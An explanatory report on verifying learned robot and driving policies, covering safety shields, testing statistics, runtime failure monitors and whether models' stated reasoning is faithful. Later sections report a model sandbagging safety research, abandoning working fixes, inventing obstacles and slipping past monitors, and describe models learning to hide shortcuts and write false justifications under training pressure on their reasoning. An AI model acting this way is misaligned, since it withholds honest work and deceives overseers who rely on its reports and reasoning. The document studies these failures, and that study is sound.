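A safety network can follow its rules and still act on a wrong measurement. On the real robot, Corsi and colleagues' software assigns the maximum distance of three metres to any laser direction without a valid reading, so the robot treats missing data as clear space. The software also averages the last three to five scans, at about ten scans per second. If a hand appears ten centimetres in front of the robot, a five-scan average falls below the 20-centimetre limit only after all five scans include the hand. At the speed used in the simulator, the robot would travel about ten centimetres in that time. The 11 laser directions are 18 degrees apart, which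 leaves gaps of about six centimetres at a distance of 20 centimetres, so the lasers could miss a thin chair leg.

This is partly a design choice. Engineers could treat a missing reading as an obstacle, but the robot would then often stop unnecessarily. Designers of rules for software agents face the same choice. Reddy and colleagues let a call go ahead if the check crashes, whereas the system in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* blocks it.

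Rules that depend on meaning are harder. Corsi and colleagues exclude them, giving the example of not placing a glass cup near the edge of a table. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites earlier work that applies barrier functions to such rules, so they can be expressed mathematically. For the melted bowl, h could be the distance between plastic objects and hot surfaces. But the robot needs a network to recognise plastic and heat before it can compute h, and any mistake the network makes carries over to the filter.

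Checks on tool calls have a similar gap. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) cut the success rate of attacks on agents from 39.9% to 1.0% with rules about tool names and arguments. These rules don't cover attacks that change only what the agent writes, such as a false sentence in a summary that the user then acts on.

### Is it enough to prevent harm?

A safety layer leaves some useful evidence. If it stops the robot from driving into an obstacle, a log can record the rule it applied, the sensor readings and the command it replaced. These fully explain why the robot stopped, but not why the policy proposed driving into the obstacle.

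How much more an investigator can learn depends on what passes between the two networks. In FEARL's custom indoor version, the vector has 12 numbers with fixed meanings: the chosen target, the positions of all three targets, and the robot's own position and heading. An investigator could see from these that the foundation model had picked the wrong target. The VLA version passes 16 unnamed numbers. Without the shield, it did better than the readable version (80.1% against 73.1%), but with the shield it did slightly worse (68.2% against 71.3%). The two versions also differed in their models and training, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of readability, but the readable interface did not clearly reduce performance here.

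A shield that works well can also make a policy look better than it is. The real robot succeeded equally often with and without the shield, but without it the policy collided in more than a quarter of runs. A developer who saw only the shielded runs would not know this. Similarly, in one self-driving test a backup system hid a planner's failure. Developers can avoid this problem by reporting how often the shield intervened along with the results.

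The main defence of the approach is that physical harm matters more than a missing explanation. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) stress in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that a robot's unsafe actions can be irreversible, whereas a filter can still remove harmful text after a model has written it. This argument is strong for collisions, because most people would prefer a robot that can't drive into them to one that can explain a collision afterwards.

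The argument is weaker for harms that no rule or sensor covers. A collision filter would have let the kitchen robot lower the bowl gently onto the hot ring, and the filter's log would have recorded only that no rule applied.

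## What can testing and runtime monitoring establish instead of proof?

Testing can catch harms that no rule or sensor covers. A person who sees a kitchen robot put a plastic bowl on a hot stove can mark the trial as a failure, even if nobody anticipated the danger. After enough trials, testers can estimate how often the robot fails.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a robot fails with the same probability p in every trial, and the trials are independent, so that one result tells you nothing about the next. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, testers usually look for the p at which such a record would turn up only 5% of the time:

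(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. A robot with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95 out of 100 such tests. One observed failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. The times in the table assume two minutes per trial, including resetting the kitchen.

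| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure | Time for the clean test on one robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months |

If developers retrain the policy after a failure, they have a new policy and, strictly, have to start counting again.

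Trials can easily fail to be independent. Suppose testers run 3,000 clean trials by repeating 100 trials in each of 30 kitchens. If failure depends almost entirely on the kitchen, they have tested only about 30 cases, and the bound on the failure rate is 10%, not 0.1%. In *RESCUE*, a study of robot alarms, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) estimated how much one monitor added to the cost of each completed task, in units of one robot reset. The 95% interval was 0.03 to 0.14 when they treated every run as independent, but widened to 0.02 to 0.28 when they allowed for the runs being variations on only ten basic tasks.

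The formula also holds only if the test conditions match the conditions of use. A factory can arrange this by giving a robot the same part in the same place all day. But people buy a general policy because it should work in kitchens where nobody has tested it, and the more it can do, the more untested jobs they will give it. π0.5's success rate fell from over 90% to about 21% when testers moved the objects, so a policy's record in one setting may reveal little about how it will perform in another.

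Testers can reduce this problem by choosing kitchens at random from the homes where the robot will work. The bound then applies to the average over those homes, though any one home could be much worse. Rare situations need separate tests. If a plastic bowl and a hot ring come together in one tidy-up in 1,000, then 3,000 random trials will include about three such cases. A robot that melts the bowl half the time would still have about a 22% chance of completing all 3,000 trials without melting one. Testers could instead stage 300 trials with a plastic bowl and a hot ring and, if the robot never failed, conclude that it fails in under 1% of such cases. They have to think of the hazard in advance, but they don't have to define a hot ring in terms of pixels.

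### What a fleet's record shows

Self-driving cars have the longest test records. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the American research institute RAND, applied the same reasoning to American roads, where about 1.09 people died per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives a requirement of 275 million miles without a death, which 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires observing nearly 100 deaths. Injuries are about 70 times as common, so the equivalent claim about them would require about 4 million miles without one.

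No company was close to the larger figures in 2016. By the end of September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel, mostly in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The company reported about 90% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, and about 80% fewer with any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in those cities. This is strong evidence that the fleet injures fewer people per mile than human drivers do on such streets.

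The 127-million-mile record is weaker evidence about deaths. At the rate RAND used, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average about 1.4 deaths over that distance and have a one-in-four chance of recording none. The record also combines many software versions, and the cars had extra sensors and separate checks on driving plans, so nobody can credit the result to a learned model alone. It also doesn't show how the same cars would do in a city with heavy snow.

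A low average injury rate can also hide a particular fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because some cars had driven past stopped school buses. Such encounters are too rare to have much effect on injuries per mile.

### Testing robots on hardware and in generated worlds

Robot arms have no comparable operating record, so researchers run controlled trials. The survey *No Free Checker* describes how testers randomise the order of the policies, hide which one is running, and fix the number of trials in advance so that they can't stop when the results look good. In RoboArena, people compare two policies without knowing which is which, and the organisers combine the preferences into a ranking. RoboChallenge runs submitted policies on a shared fleet of real robots, so developers don't score their own work. AutoEval runs without supervision for 24 hours and uses a trained classifier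 to judge whether each attempt succeeded.

The success criterion can be as important as the number of trials. If "clear the table" means only that nothing remains on the table, a run that melts a bowl can still count as a success. The survey found that, across benchmarks with a separate safety check, policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

Simulators let testers run many trials, including ones that would cause damage in the real world. Some researchers now replace the simulator with a world model, a network that generates video of what would happen after a robot's movements. VeoEval uses one to test policies in ordinary, unfamiliar and deliberately difficult scenes, and a person judges each video. How far these results can be trusted depends mainly on whether the generated attempts end as real ones would. If the video shows a gripper closing on a mug it would really have missed,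 the policy looks better than it is.

An automatic judge can also be less accurate on generated video than on recordings of the same tasks, by about eight percentage points in GE-Sim 2.0. A run of 300,000 generated trials with no recorded failures therefore puts an upper bound on the failure rate only in the generated world, and only to the extent that the judge is accurate.

The SureSim method uses a few real trials to correct the results of many simulated ones. If the simulated success rate is 85%, and paired real and simulated trials show that the simulator overstates success by 10 points on average, the corrected estimate is 75%. The margin of error depends largely on how much the difference varies from trial to trial, so a simulator with a consistent error can still be useful. The correction applies only to the policy and conditions in the paired trials.

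### How a runtime monitor raises an alarm

A runtime monitor applies the same statistics while the robot is working. Most recent monitors follow four steps.

1. They read a signal from the policy, such as its planned movements or its activations.
2. They turn the signal into a failure score at each moment.
3. They compare the score with a threshold that developers set beforehand.
4. When the score crosses the threshold, they raise an alarm, and the robot stops, tries something else or hands control to a person.

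A runtime monitor can estimate a policy's uncertainty by asking it for several movements from the same observation and measuring how much they differ. It can also check consistency over time. Because the policy plans a chunk of movements and replans before the chunk ends, the monitor can compare the overlapping parts of successive plans. Agia uses this comparison to detect erratic behaviour, and adds a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing, because a robot can move smoothly while doing the wrong thing.

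*ActProbe* (2026) describes a detector that reads only the movements the policy outputs and a description of the task, so an outside auditor could use it without access to the network's weights. Other monitors check a movement before the robot makes it. *Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that scores each proposed chunk of movements in about 0.18 seconds and has the policy generate another if the score is too low. In simulation, it let through 2% of the invalid movements and raised the average success rate from 30.8% to 37.6%.

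Developers often set the threshold by conformal prediction, which uses past scores to limit the rate of future errors. In the simplest version, they might record the highest failure score from each of 99 successful runs and use the 95th smallest as the threshold. If a new successful run comes from the same source as the old ones, its highest score is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among the 99 recorded scores. It can exceed the threshold in at most five of these positions, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

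For a false-alarm limit of α and n successful runs, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A 5% limit needs at least 19 runs, and a 0.1% limit needs at least 999. The limit holds for any failure score, even one that is useless for detecting failures, because the method uses only the ranking of the scores.

The proof requires exchangeability, meaning that reordering the old and new runs would not change their joint probability. Runs from one unchanged policy on one fixed mixture of tasks meet this condition, but runs on new tasks generally do not. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that standard practice is nevertheless to set the threshold on familiar tasks and test the detector on unfamiliar ones. The guarantee also limits only false alarms on successful runs, not how many failures the monitor misses.

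### SAFE and a successor

*SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector for VLAs. A small network takes the activations from the VLA's last layer and outputs a failure score. Its training runs are labelled only as successes or failures, without the time at which things went wrong. The threshold for the score varies over the course of a run and is calibrated by conformal prediction. The detector adds less than a millisecond to each step.

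In simulated tests on tasks that were not in its training data, SAFE gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one about 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the best alternative. The real-arm data include 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks. In one of the two illustrated failures, the alarm came after the robot had frozen, and in the other it came after an object had slipped from the gripper.

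If a whole run is labelled as failed, a failure detector partly learns what a robot looks like after the mistake. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained their detector only on what came before the mistake. Another AI model marked the moment of failure in the videos, at a cost of about one cent per failed run.

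The table gives the share of failures each detector caught at or before that moment, averaged over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A detector that flagged runs at random would therefore score roughly 20%.

| Test | *SAFE* | Podolinsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, familiar tasks | 62.5 | 67.8 |
| Simulation, an unfamiliar skill | 30.1 | 39.0 |
| Real arm, familiar tasks | 44.5 | 47.6 |
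| Real arm, an unfamiliar task | 25.1 | 25.8 |

In simulation, the newer detector is better at recognising trouble in unfamiliar skills, but neither detector did much better than chance on an unfamiliar task with a real arm. The real-arm results also varied widely between tasks. Results can also depend on who runs the comparison. *ActProbe* reports a clear lead over SAFE on unseen tasks, but in tests by Podolinsky and colleagues, ActProbe did much worse than SAFE.

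Podolinsky and colleagues also chose thresholds that limit both false alarms and missed failures, using a procedure that returns no threshold if the evidence is too weak. Depending on the target, it returned none in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated experiments. When it returned one, both limits always held on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40 to 86% of cases and the limit on missed failures in 57 to 90%. A standard conformal threshold met its false-alarm target in only 57 to 71% of experiments on familiar tasks and at most 21% on unfamiliar ones. The familiar-task result doesn't contradict the conformal proof, which limits the average false-alarm rate over possible sets of calibration runs, so the rate for an individual threshold can exceed the target.

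An operator also needs to know how often an alarm is genuine, which depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose a detector catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of successes. If half of all runs fail, 89% of its alarms are genuine, but if one run in 20 fails, only 30% are. The same detector's alarms therefore become less reliable as the policy improves, and an operator who gets many false alarms may start to ignore them.

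### Is the alarm worth acting on?

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested whether acting on an alarm helps. During simulated runs, they saved the complete state every 8 or 10 steps, then restarted from each saved point many times. In some restarts the policy continued directly, while in others the arm first followed a fixed recovery routine of pausing, releasing any object it was holding and moving back.

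For one VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, only 14 of 66 failed runs had any point from which continuing offered at least a 50% chance of success. Allowing a switch to the recovery routine raised this to 34. In those runs, the last such point came at a median of step 64 out of 220. A monitor that watches for a lack of movement caught 88% of failures, but it raised its alarm at step 133 on average, often too late to rescue the attempt.

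Even a low rate of false alarms could cancel the savings from stopping failing attempts early. In these tests, 13.7% of attempts failed. The team assumed that a typical successful attempt costs a tenth as much as resetting the robot. Immediately stopping an attempt that will fail saves 0.23 resets, while wrongly stopping a good one costs about 1.3, because the robot must be reset and start again. In 1,000 attempts, detecting every failure immediately would save about 31 resets, but false alarms in 2.8% of the successful attempts would cancel that saving. The movement monitor, set for a 5% false-alarm rate, reached 7.25%. A detector modelled on SAFE, also set for 5%, reached 26.5% on tasks outside its calibration data. No monitor clearly lowered costs in the main tests, though the SAFE-style one did in some tests with a deliberately weakened policy.

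This result depends heavily on how much harm a failure does. Every failed attempt in the study ran out of time, so stopping early saved only time. If stopping a failing run also prevented damage equivalent to five resets, then by the same formula a detector that caught every failure could wrongly stop about 40% of good runs before the false alarms outweighed the benefit. Frequent false alarms may be acceptable for a robot that could burn someone.

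The study also shows that a common measure can make a monitor look better than it is. Every failure lasted the full 220 steps, so a "detector" that only counted steps separated failures from successes perfectly. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) reports that its monitor ranked failed runs above successful ones 99.1% of the time for π0.5. That figure calls for caution because it doesn't, on its own, establish that the warnings come early enough to help.

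### The trade-off between cheap and trustworthy checks

*No Free Checker* compares all these methods, which it calls verifiers, on two scales. Availability covers how few resources a verdict takes, how early in a run it arrives and how often one can request it. Credibility is how reliably a high score indicates that the robot did the task well. The survey sorts verifiers into four families by who or what makes the judgement.

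| Source of the judgement | Availability | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Low, because each verdict takes human time | High, because a person can judge what the task was for |
| A written rule or proof | High once the needed measurements exist | High if the rule, measurements and physical model are right |
| A separate trained model | High, with verdicts possible at every step | Depends on how well it copes with unfamiliar cases |
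| The policy's own signals | Highest, because the policy has already computed them | Indirect, because they describe the policy and not the result |

The survey's main finding is that credibility falls as availability rises. This pattern comes from comparing methods, not from a correlation between measured quantities, and part of it follows from the definitions. An early verdict is a prediction, so it usually gives less information than one made after the robot has finished.

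Written rules fit the pattern least well. A thermometer and a line of code can check a ring's temperature thousands of times an hour, and the result is highly credible. The difficulty is in fitting the thermometer and knowing beforehand that temperature matters. Human judgement can also be less credible than the table suggests. A person scoring a video could easily overlook a red lamp in a cluttered kitchen, and according to the survey, researchers seldom report the error rates of their human judges.

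The finding is best supported for policies' own signals. A score based on activations reflects how the policy represents the run, so it can miss a failure that the policy represents much like an ordinary success. If the kitchen robot learned from demonstrations that bowls often go on hobs, its activations might look entirely normal as it lowered the plastic bowl onto one.

Combining methods can ease the trade-off, as SureSim does by correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones. But training a policy to score well on its own monitor can undo the benefit. The policy may learn movements that the monitor wrongly accepts, and the conformal guarantee no longer applies because the new runs differ from the calibration runs. The survey suggests also scoring the retrained policy with verifiers that were not used in its training. If only the original monitor's score rises, the policy has probably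 learned to exploit that monitor's errors.

### A failure rate without a reason

A failure rate summarises many decisions but doesn't explain any one of them. Even if the kitchen robot had cleared 300,000 tables before it melted the bowl, the resident would not know why it chose the hob, and the engineer would not know what to repair.

Some monitors label the type of failure as well as raising an alarm. Podolinsky and colleagues' detector sorts failures into ten types, such as a failed grasp or a wrong destination. On unfamiliar tasks with the real arm, its top prediction was only 8% better than always choosing the most common type. Even a correct label would describe what went wrong without giving the cause. For the melted bowl, "wrong destination" would be correct but would only tell the resident what they already know.

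Testers can narrow down why a robot acted as it did by changing one thing at a time. They could rebuild the kitchen and run 50 trials with the warning lamp lit and 50 with it covered. If the robot put the bowl on the hob equally often in both, the lamp probably had little effect. Swapping the plastic bowl for a steel saucepan would test whether the object mattered. If the lamp made no difference, testers would need evidence other than the robot's movements to learn whether the policy had detected it.

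## Do the reasons a policy states explain what it does?

Some policies write text that might be evidence of why they acted as they did. These reasoning policies describe the scene briefly and write a plan before acting, and the text becomes an extra input to the part of the network that generates the movement. If the kitchen robot had written "The worktop is full and the hob is free, so put the bowl on the hob", the investigator could have read that as well as examining the images and weights.

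Policies state their reasons in different ways. Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from Nvidia, generates one sentence giving a manoeuvre and its cause, such as nudging right because a stopped truck blocks the left side of the lane. AutoVLA, another driving model, generates several steps of reasoning. DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm, generates new text for every ten steps of movement.

Developers offer this text for two purposes. It can improve performance by letting the policy break a hard decision into steps and use general knowledge from its pretraining, and it appears to provide a record for audits. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* that the usual evaluations can't support the second use. They score the text against reference answers and the path against a recorded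 drive, and a model can do well on both even if its path doesn't depend on its text.

### Useful reasoning and faithful reasoning

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves a policy's decisions, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that produced them. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. For example, training a network to describe scenes might make it better at detecting pedestrians, even if no particular sentence it writes affects the steering.

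In one example, a car changes lane and its policy gives a fallen tree blocking the road as the reason. If that reason is faithful, the car should stay in its lane when the tree is absent.

With o for the observation, z for the text and a for the action, a reasoning policy has the form

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) · π(a | z, o)

The policy produces the text from the images, then produces the movement from both the text and the images. Because the last factor includes the images, o, the movement can depend on them directly and ignore the text. Foutter and colleagues' strictest definition of faithfulness requires the last factor to be π(a | z), so the images can affect the movement only through the text. If a tester replaced "keep lane" with "turn right", the car would have to turn right. One sentence can't convey the exact curve of a road, so a practical driving policy will need the images too,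 and the useful measurement is how much the text contributes to the movement.

### Rewriting the reason

Manalu and colleagues tested four driving models on recorded scenes. They let each model write its reason, edited the text, fed it back in, and measured the average shift in the planned path. Even a paraphrase can shift the path slightly, so they subtracted the shift a paraphrase caused. For scale, they also measured the shift from blanking the camera images.

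The table gives the effect of each edit as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras. ORION's figures come from different scenes from the other figures.

| Edit to the model's reason | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 25.9 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 0.2 |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 17.1 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Rewrite the decision so that it is wrong | 10.1 | −0.7 | 14.9 | 19.5 |
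| Negate the decision with a fixed template | 1.4 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 18.3 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 4.3 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 14.5 |

For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text mattered more than its meaning. Deleting AutoVLA's stated reason moved its path more than twice as far as making the reason wrong did. ORION's result is partly due to its planner receiving an internal summary instead of the written words.

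Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Its text can influence its driving: a wrong decision in the text moved its path by 0.64 metres on average and 2.1 metres at the end, which could put a car in the wrong lane. But deleting the text moved the path barely more than rewording it did, so the reasons the model writes for itself usually seem to add little to what it would do from the images alone.

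When a tester changes the stated reason to "the path ahead is clear", a car that still brakes for a pedestrian is safer than one that follows the text. But if a car ignores its stated reason, a crash investigator can't treat that reason as the cause of the braking.

Manalu and colleagues also checked, without editing the text, whether each car went the way its text indicated. When AutoVLA wrote that it would go left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. The path matched the text in only 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo 1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, no better than chance. The test uses only the path's endpoint, so a car that moves left around a truck and then returns to its lane could count as a mismatch. This might explain some of the low scores, but the median endpoints of Alpamayo 1.5's "left" and "right" paths were only a centimetre apart.

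AutoVLA's path usually matched the direction stated in its text, but editing the text barely changed the path. The text and path probably match because both follow from the same images and route instruction. An auditor therefore can't tell from agreement alone whether a stated reason produced the action.

### Changing the scene

In another test, Manalu and colleagues erased objects that the models had named as reasons, such as a stopped truck, from the camera images, along with their shadows and reflections. They then reran each model on 104 to 164 of these cases. The new text consistently left out the erased object, which is good evidence that the text depends on the images. The path did not always follow the new text. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's path stayed about the same although its stated plan changed from nudging right to nudging left. The paper gives examples of this mismatch but doesn't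 report how often it happened.

Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 German driving scenes, and had Google's Gemini model judge whether each model's text and path were sensible responses. Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the hazard in its text in 16.9% of scenes and in its path in 15.4%, but it responded in both, and consistently, in only 4.6%. In one scene it wrote that it would yield to a cyclist, then steered without slowing down. None of the models had trained on generated images, so these rates probably understate how often they would respond to real hazards.

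### Correcting a mistaken reason

If an action follows from the stated reason, correcting a wrong reason should improve the action. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Alpamayo 1.5 and DeepThinkVLA without changing either policy's weights. The researchers trained a separate model, TRUST, on tens of thousands of labelled reasoning texts for each policy. As the policy writes its reasoning, TRUST uses the images and the words so far to estimate how likely the finished text is to be correct. If the estimate falls below a threshold, TRUST shifts the policy's choice of next word towards words that make a correct text more likely.

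On Alpamayo 1.5, this raised the share of correct reasons from 75.9% to 90.0%, as judged by another AI model. The corrections included removing a mention of a nonexistent stopped vehicle and adding a real stop sign that had been left out. Karnik and colleagues then ran the policy in a simulator on 888 recorded clips. The overall collision rate fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which could be chance. On the 300 hardest clips, it fell from 15.3% to 10.7% (46 collisions to 32).

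The team chose those 300 clips because the uncorrected policy strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded drive in them. Almost any second attempt looks better when compared with a policy's worst runs. But with a simpler method, which generated four reasons and used the one TRUST rated highest, the policy still collided in 15.3% of the same clips, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. The simpler method had also raised the share of correct reasons to 85.9%, which suggests better reasons don't reliably reduce collisions, even in this model.

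DeepThinkVLA's stated reasons became more accurate, but it did not complete more tasks. Correct statements about whether the gripper was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, and correct choices of action rose from 68.8% to 85.9%. Over 1,509 simulated tasks, the success rate went from 78.9% to 78.3%, as the corrections turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

Karnik and colleagues then compared what the policy wrote about its gripper with what the gripper did next. When the uncorrected text stated an intention to grasp or release something, the gripper did so 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time, and otherwise stayed still. Staying still need not contradict the text, because the arm may still be travelling towards the object, but the opposite movements are harder to explain. When the text stated an intention to release, the gripper closed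 nearly three times as often as it opened.

In a further test on 100 tasks, the policy succeeded 86% of the time with its own text, 89% with correct text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text at all. These differences could be due to chance. Editing the text changed about a fifth of the gripper commands, but the changes had no clear relation to the meaning of the words.

The two studies of Alpamayo 1.5 may both be right, because they looked mainly at different decisions. Manalu and colleagues found that the model's stated directions were uninformative, in a test that covered steering. Karnik and colleagues, who looked mainly at braking, found that correcting the model's reasons reduced collisions. With TRUST, the model wrote more than twice as many statements about slowing or stopping, and it exceeded the recorded driver's speed by less on average (2.27 metres per second, down from 2.57).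 A policy's text could influence its speed more than its steering, so developers should measure the link between text and actions separately for each kind of decision.

### Software agents

Researchers often test the stated reasoning of software agents by adding a hint to a question, checking whether it changes the model's answer, and then looking for any mention of the hint in the reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes such a test. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded wrong answers that followed the hint, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

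Both models are old by current standards, and the test may be too strict. Exame also describes work that Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava presented in July 2026, which found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the texts that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. The hint test therefore measures how often the text names an influence, and may underestimate how often the text reflects one.

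The written reasoning of newer models can also fail to explain their behaviour. In November 2026, OpenAI described sessions in which GPT-6 Astra did poor work on safety research, for example by abandoning solutions that worked or reporting obstacles that did not exist. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026) quotes the company's finding that in most of these sessions the reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the hidden checklist when the task was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as improving AI capabilities. A researcher at OpenAI said there was no evidence of a strategy and that the model might simply treat such tasks as suspect.

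Reading the reasoning can make a monitor worse. Exame reports a simulated security test by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of GPT-6 Astra breaking rules. The reviewer missed 19% of the violations when it read only the actions, and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. The published account doesn't give the number of records or explain why the reviewer did worse with the reasoning. A plausible justification may have persuaded it. The institute also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. In other tests, presented at the ICML conference, reading the reasoning exposed problems that a monitor missed when it read only the actions.

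### When training penalises the text

If developers also use a reasoning monitor in training, penalising a model whenever its text reveals bad behaviour, the model can learn to keep the behaviour and stop mentioning it. Suppose a model scores 1 point for passing a test by a shortcut and an average of 0.6 for trying to solve the problem properly, and loses 0.7 if its text mentions the shortcut. Taking the shortcut then scores 0.3 if the text mentions it and 1 if it doesn't. Training favours the highest score, which here comes from taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

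Google saw this effect when a penalty for shortcuts mistakenly reached a model's written reasoning during a training run, as Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During it, words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

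Monitoring only the text would have suggested that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, although it comes from a single pair of runs.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalising "bad thoughts" did not stop most misbehaviour and led models to hide their intentions. OpenAI therefore advised developers not to apply strong training pressure to the reasoning. According to a Google report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google also avoids training directly against its monitors, so that the reasoning remains useful for detecting problems.

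A policy's readable reasoning can disappear even if the policy hasn't learned to hide anything. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) argue in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* that language is too coarse for controlling a robot, because one written step covers many movements and can't express precise geometry. Their policy reasons in lists of numbers that it never converts into words. It raised subtask success over π0.5 by 40.4% on one real robot and 26.3% on another. If such gains hold up, developers will have a commercial reason to drop the text.

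### Can training make the reasons match?

Foutter and colleagues tried to strengthen the link between text and action through training. Their policy writes a scene description, a justification and a choice of manoeuvre, then outputs a path. A second network, Pinocchio, checks five links in this sequence, and the policy earns more reward when the links are consistent. The table gives the percentage of cases that passed each check on about 20,000 German driving scenes, after training on American scenes.

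| Check | Before this training | Trained only to match the human driver's path | Trained with Pinocchio as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description fits the images | 48.0 | 51.7 | 69.2 |
| Justification fits the description | 68.5 | 72.7 | 86.4 |
| Manoeuvre fits the justification | 95.1 | 95.5 | 97.3 |
| Path fits the manoeuvre | 60.1 | 73.6 | 82.5 |
| Path fits the justification | 43.2 | 59.1 | 71.1 |
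| All five | 27.7 | 43.4 | 61.4 |

The more consistent policy was only slightly less accurate. Its average distance from the human driver's path was 4.32 metres, compared with 4.17 metres for a policy trained on the path alone. Nearly four in ten cases still failed at least one check.

Foutter and colleagues prove that a perfectly faithful policy would pass every check, provided the checks are right. But an unfaithful policy could also pass, by computing its path from the images and separately writing text that fits it. A failed check therefore counts against a stated reason, but passing doesn't establish that the reason caused the path.

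Gemini also supplied the labels that trained Pinocchio and then scored the final results. Its labels agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87 to 95% of cases, but some of the improvement may still come from learning what Gemini accepts. The added-hazard scenes were a more independent test. The policy trained with Pinocchio responded consistently in text and path in 7.6% of these 66 scenes, against 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. That is about five scenes against three, too few to show a real difference. The Pinocchio-trained policy's path responded in 31.8% of the scenes and its text in only 18.2%, so in at least nine scenes the car reacted to a hazard that its text did not properly acknowledge.

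Pinocchio's reward also puts training pressure on the text. Unlike Google's accidental penalty, it rewards agreement between the text and the car's actions, so the policy loses no reward for admitting to a bad plan if the car then carries it out. But the policy may learn to exploit the checker's errors, as with any monitor used in training, so developers should also test the trained policy by editing its reasons or removing objects from the scene.

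### Why imperfect reasoning is still worth reading

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Is Not Explainability* that chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. Its defenders mostly make the narrower claim that it is useful for monitoring. Monitoring requires only that some of the bad plans appear in the text, whereas explaining a decision requires the text to contain what actually produced that decision.

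The evidence for the narrower claim is strong. OpenAI's models often wrote out plans to cheat on a coding task in their reasoning, and the company's paper *CoT Monitoring* found that a monitor that read this reasoning performed much better than one that saw only actions and outputs. Google describes monitoring the reasoning as one of its most effective techniques. At the end of Google's spoiled training run, the model still mentioned 63.6% of its shortcuts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from several leading laboratories and institutes, calls this kind of monitoring a new and fragile opportunity.

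A policy's stated reasoning is probably most reliable when the model needs it to do the task. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Google's tests, Gemini 4 Argon can often evade a monitor of its reasoning, but doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. An agent that has to plan fifty steps may be unable to work them out without writing them down. A robot arm can close its gripper without any written reasoning, which is consistent with the weak links Karnik and colleagues found between reasoning and action in DeepThinkVLA.

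### What an auditor can infer

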